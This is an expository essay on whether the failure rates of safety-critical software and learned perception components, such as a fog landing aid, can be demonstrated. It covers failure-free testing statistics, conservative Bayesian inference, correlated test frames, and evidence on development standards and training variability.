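The developer of an aircraft that lands in fog by camera alone needs evidence that its network gives dangerously wrong guidance less than once in 10 million flight hours, the limit for a hazardous failure. The developer could try to measure this rate in tests, or argue that a team following strict enough rules will achieve it. Statisticians have serious doubts about the measurements, and there is little data on how much the rules help.

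### Hours of testing for each target

As with test images, a failure-free test supports a rate of about three divided by its length. If a component fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). For 95% confidence, this has to be 5%:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

| Target rate | Limit for | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running non-stop | 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
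|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁵ hours | Major failures (level C) | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 10⁷ hours | Hazardous failures (level B) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 10⁹ hours | Catastrophic failures (level A) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

A manufacturer with a large test fleet could just about log enough hours to support the limit for major failures. Even a perfect service record can't support the limit for catastrophic failures, because that would take 3 billion hours and no aircraft type has flown anywhere near that many.

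Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in this kind of calculation means a component worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the component meets the target isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the target was before the test.

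### The argument that nobody can measure such rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that it is infeasible to measure very low failure rates by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

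Developers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a repaired program's failure rate from the pattern of its past failures. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

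Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns from testing in failure data from a command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

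Littlewood and Strigini also show that, for an assessor with no prior opinion, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without one. A thousand failure-free hours therefore provide little evidence about the next billion.

Both pairs accept giving software a failure rate, since the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when the rest of the system has them, but they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the strictest targets.

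Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. One was to require less of the software, and the other was to stop trying to measure its reliability by experiment. Aviation mostly chose the second. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating SIL 4 systems, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

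The British nuclear industry offers an example of the first option. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, report that the target for the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station was one failure in 1,000 demands, and the target for the hardwired secondary system was one in 10,000. About 4,600 failure-free demands would support the software's target with 99% confidence, which is a practical number to run.

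### Claims that need less testing

The argument that testing is infeasible is weaker for systems that handle inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated the average testing time before the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second. It is 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. They set the slower case aside because flight controls can't be slowed down.

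Some learned components act rarely. A network for choosing a cruising altitude might make a few recommendations per flight, and a computer could run it on millions of stored cases overnight. The computer could process stored photographs of runways almost as quickly, but someone would first have to collect and label them.

A developer can also split a target into parts that are easier to measure. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) does this by measuring how often obstacles appear and, separately, how often the perception system fails on one. For example, if a dangerous obstacle appears once in 1,000 miles and the system misses at most one in 1,000, the car misses a dangerous obstacle at most once in a million miles. About 3,000 encounters without a miss would support the figure for the perception system, whereas supporting the combined figure by driving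 would take about 3 million miles.

The same reasoning could apply to the landing aid. If an aircraft needs the aid in fog on one flight in 1,000, and each flight lasts an hour, the aid can fail on one foggy approach in 10,000 and still meet the limit of one failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 approaches without a failure instead of 30 million hours, but every approach has to be in fog, where the network probably performs worst. An authority might also refuse to let the rarity of fog count towards the limit, since fog is the reason for installing the aid.

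*CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. This can reveal a weakness that an average over all situations would hide, but it usually takes more data. To support the same rate in each of 20 kinds of situation, a developer needs 20 times as many trials as for the average alone.

Even so, not every target is practical. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many images it would take to show that redundant perception systems make a car safer than a human driver. Their lowest figure was about 5 billion, based on choices they considered problematic, and their highest was nearly 500 trillion.

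In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require measurement. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Adding what assessors already know

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, such as the quality of the design or the record of similar systems. An assessor first expresses that evidence as a probability for every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities after the test. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of initial probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the probabilities the assessor started with.

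Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that the component meets a design goal. The method then finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with this statement.

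Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit *p*. In the worst case, a good component only just meets the goal, and a bad one only just exceeds the limit. After *n* hours without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below the limit is at least

θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*))

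Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, using miles instead of hours. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and the design goal was to be 100 times safer. The table shows how far the cars would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Prior confidence that the cars meet the design goal | Miles needed |
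|---|---|
| Not used (classical calculation) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The same formula gives these figures for a hazardous aircraft failure, with a limit of one in 10 million hours and a design goal 100 times stricter:

| Prior confidence | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 million |
| 80% | 16 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 94% | 1.9 million |
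| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, because they already have the confidence the test was supposed to provide. The method therefore shifts much of the burden of proof to the evidence for the assessor's prior confidence, which for a new component comes largely from its design and development. For catastrophic failures, even an assessor with 90% prior confidence would still need about 750 million hours of flight.

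The conservative method also requires far more miles than the classical one after a failure. For one of the limits that Zhao and colleagues examined, a car with a single fatality needs 3.9 billion miles rather than 243 million.

Conservative assumptions can also increase the amount of testing needed when nothing fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a system must handle without failure to justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who considers every failure probability equally likely needs 4,602. A conservative assessor who adopts only part of that opinion needs 46,861. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating the strictest targets is often still infeasible.

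Service records also have to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied components that choose between two answers, such as a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. If the log records a failure but not whether the monitor missed a danger or intervened for no reason, an assessor can badly underestimate how much failure-free operation is needed afterward to restore confidence, in one example by a factor of about 1,000.

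### Why video frames are poor trials

All these calculations need to change if one failure makes the next more likely, as it does in video. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a perception system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain may be independent from one image to the next, but if the car's shiny surface causes the error, the system will probably repeat it in every image until the car has passed.

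Salako and Zhao use a model that describes such runs with one extra number, the chance *c* that a failure is followed by another. Under their formula, when failures are rare, *n* correlated images provide about as much evidence as *n*(1 − *c*) independent ones. The average run of failures lasts 1/(1 − *c*) images, so the developer can estimate the equivalent number of independent images by dividing the number of images by the average run length.

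The table applies this to a landing aid that takes six images a second and has a target of one wrong image in 100,000.

| How long a typical error lasts | Images in a run | Images needed without an error | Hours with a runway in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1 | 300,000 | 14 |
| 3 seconds | 18 | 5.4 million | 250 |
| A whole one-minute approach | 360 | 108 million | 5,000 |

The last row amounts to counting one trial per approach. Even that may overstate the evidence, because some errors persist across approaches until the runway's markings change. Suppose one runway in 100 has a feature that makes the network fail every time. A developer who flies 30,000 approaches to 20 runways has an 82% chance of never encountering that feature. To have a 95% chance of encountering it, the developer would need to fly only one approach to each runway, but to about 300 runways.

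A developer who doesn't know how strongly the trials are related faces a stranger problem, in which further success eventually reduces confidence. In a simplified example, an assessor considers three possibilities before testing:

- a 60% chance that the component fails on one demand in 100,000
- a 35% chance that it fails on one in 1,000
- a 5% chance that it fails on one in 1,000, but the tests are so alike that it passes either all of them or none

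| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence in the better failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 1 million | 0.05% |

At first, the passes are evidence that the component is not the ordinary bad one. After a million passes without a failure, repetitive tests become the more likely explanation, because even the better component should have failed about ten times by then.

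Salako and Zhao prove that the worst-case confidence also eventually falls towards zero in their more general model whenever the assessor allows some chance that failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this work to tests in which failures occur.

The collapse is a worst case, and developers can counter it by showing that the tests differ in relevant ways, for instance by spreading them over many runways, cameras and seasons. It also helps if the assessor has reason to think the component might be free of faults, because a fault-free component could pass a million tests without arousing suspicion. Freedom from faults is plausible for a small program or a network with a complete proof, but hardly for a network that reads camera images.

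People who agree with Butler and Finelli could reasonably change their minds if predictions based on feasible tests held up in service. Assessors would have to publish predicted failure rates for several components, and airlines would have to fly enough hours to check them. Checking the limit on hazardous failures would take about 30 million hours per component. Supporters of the Bayesian approach could be proved wrong much sooner. If they gave 20 components 90% prior confidence and five of them failed within the first million hours, their prior judgements would be too optimistic.

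### Evidence on stricter development of ordinary software

The conservative method depends heavily on prior confidence, so an assessor needs to know how much confidence a strict process deserves. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a process whose products have all succeeded so far. If an assessor starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, 18 give 95%, and 98 give 99%.

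This is optimistic, because a product counts as a success only if it achieved its target, and for the strictest levels nobody can check that for even one product. The projects also have to be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. The US National Academies have also warned that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

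Direct comparisons between levels are more informative, though their results don't all agree. In 2003 Andy German of the British company QinetiQ described an independent analysis of software from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. The software's developers had worked to levels A and B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The analysts found errors, some affecting safety, and saw no clear difference between the two levels.

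The finding counts against the idea that each level removes a predictable share of errors, but it doesn't show that levels are useless. Level A adds little to level B except MC/DC and more independent checking, so a comparison between levels D and B might have given a different result. The functions at level A may also have been harder to program. Many flaws that analysts find by reading code never cause a failure in flight.

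An earlier study supports the extra work at level A. In 2000 Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson tested the attitude control software of a scientific satellite, first with ordinary functional tests and then with additional tests to achieve MC/DC. The additional tests found important errors that the functional tests had missed and that a weaker form of coverage could not have found. MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time. The study covered only one program and does not show how much MC/DC lowers the failure rate.

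Certified software has a good service record. As far as public accident reports show, no fatal airliner crash has resulted from certified software failing to meet its requirements. The most serious cases involve flawed requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a single faulty sensor, killing 346 people. The software largely did what its designers had specified, an example of the weakness that Holloway and Graydon identified in DO-178C.

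A less severe accident provides one of the few numerical estimates of a failure rate. In October 2008, the flight control computers of a Qantas A330 twice pitched the nose down after receiving false data about the aircraft's angle to the airflow. More than 100 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Australian investigators traced the response to a design limitation in the computers' algorithm and knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 6 million hours, which exceeds the limit.

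Good service records are evidence for aviation's whole way of working, which includes redundant hardware, trained crews, gradual changes to proven designs and investigations after every serious incident. They can't show how much of the safety comes from the software objectives, let alone how much each level adds.

### Identical training, different behaviour

Another problem with learned components is that the same process can produce different results. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called a training pipeline underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on the test set and nothing in the pipeline determines which one the developer gets.

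In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data, code and settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies recognised about 76% of ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to more than two points. Similarly, copies of a medical network detected eye disease equally well in images from familiar cameras but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

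Language models can differ even more. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the pilot thanked the engineer" and "the engineer thanked the pilot".

In 2023 Keller Jordan narrowed the problem somewhat by examining repeated training runs of standard image classifiers. Jordan found that most of the variation in their test scores came from the limited size of the test set, and that the networks performed almost equally well on the full range of images from which the test set came. A developer can therefore expect consistent average performance as long as service conditions match the data, but large differences between networks appear when conditions change.

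These experiments are a problem for anyone who relies on process evidence alone or on a held-out test. All 50 image classifiers would have had the same development records, so an auditor could not have used those records to pick out the ones that performed best on pixelated images. The held-out test scores didn't reveal the difference either.

The experiments do support tests in difficult conditions, which EASA requires at every level. They also support training the network several times to see how much the results vary, which EASA appears to leave optional at level D. A developer could then choose the copy that performs best in fog and glare, confirm the result on new images, and install it.

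### Whether stricter data and training work pays off

The most useful evidence would come from several teams building the same learned component under different rules. For example, ten teams could follow EASA's level D objectives and ten its level B objectives, and an independent group could then test all 20 networks on approaches that no team had seen. The runway sign study, the FAA's landing study and the helicopter weight study each covered a single development under one set of objectives, so they can't provide this comparison.

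In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues tested how much bad labelling a network could tolerate. They added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correct one in a simple set of handwritten digits, and the network still recognised more than 90% of the test digits. However, a landing aid that missed 10% of runways would be useless. The errors were also random, whereas real labellers often make the same mistakes as one another.

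In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for areas such as health and conservation. Of these, 92% reported at least one case in which neglected data problems caused harm later in the project. This suggests that the problem is common, but people who remember a failure may blame the data too readily, so the interviews don't show how many failures stricter rules would have prevented.

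The 20-team experiment is feasible only for fairly unreliable networks. Suppose networks built under the looser rules miss one runway in 1,000 and those built under the stricter rules miss one in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the experiment would need about 47,000 independent approaches per group, and more if the teams vary in skill. If both rates were 1,000 times lower, it would need about 47 million per group. Butler and Finelli pointed out the same limit for ordinary software. Experiments can compare methods at low or moderate reliability, but applying the result to the strictest levels requires extrapolation.

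Even so, such an experiment could give either side a reason to reconsider. If the level B networks did no better on the unseen approaches, supporters of graded objectives would have to explain what the extra work achieves. If networks with equal test scores failed less often in new conditions when their developers had followed stricter rules, engineers who would judge only the finished model, as Pham and Ford propose, would have to explain why. D'Amour and colleagues have already shown that models with equal scores can behave differently. Nobody yet knows how well a developer's records predict which network will behave better.
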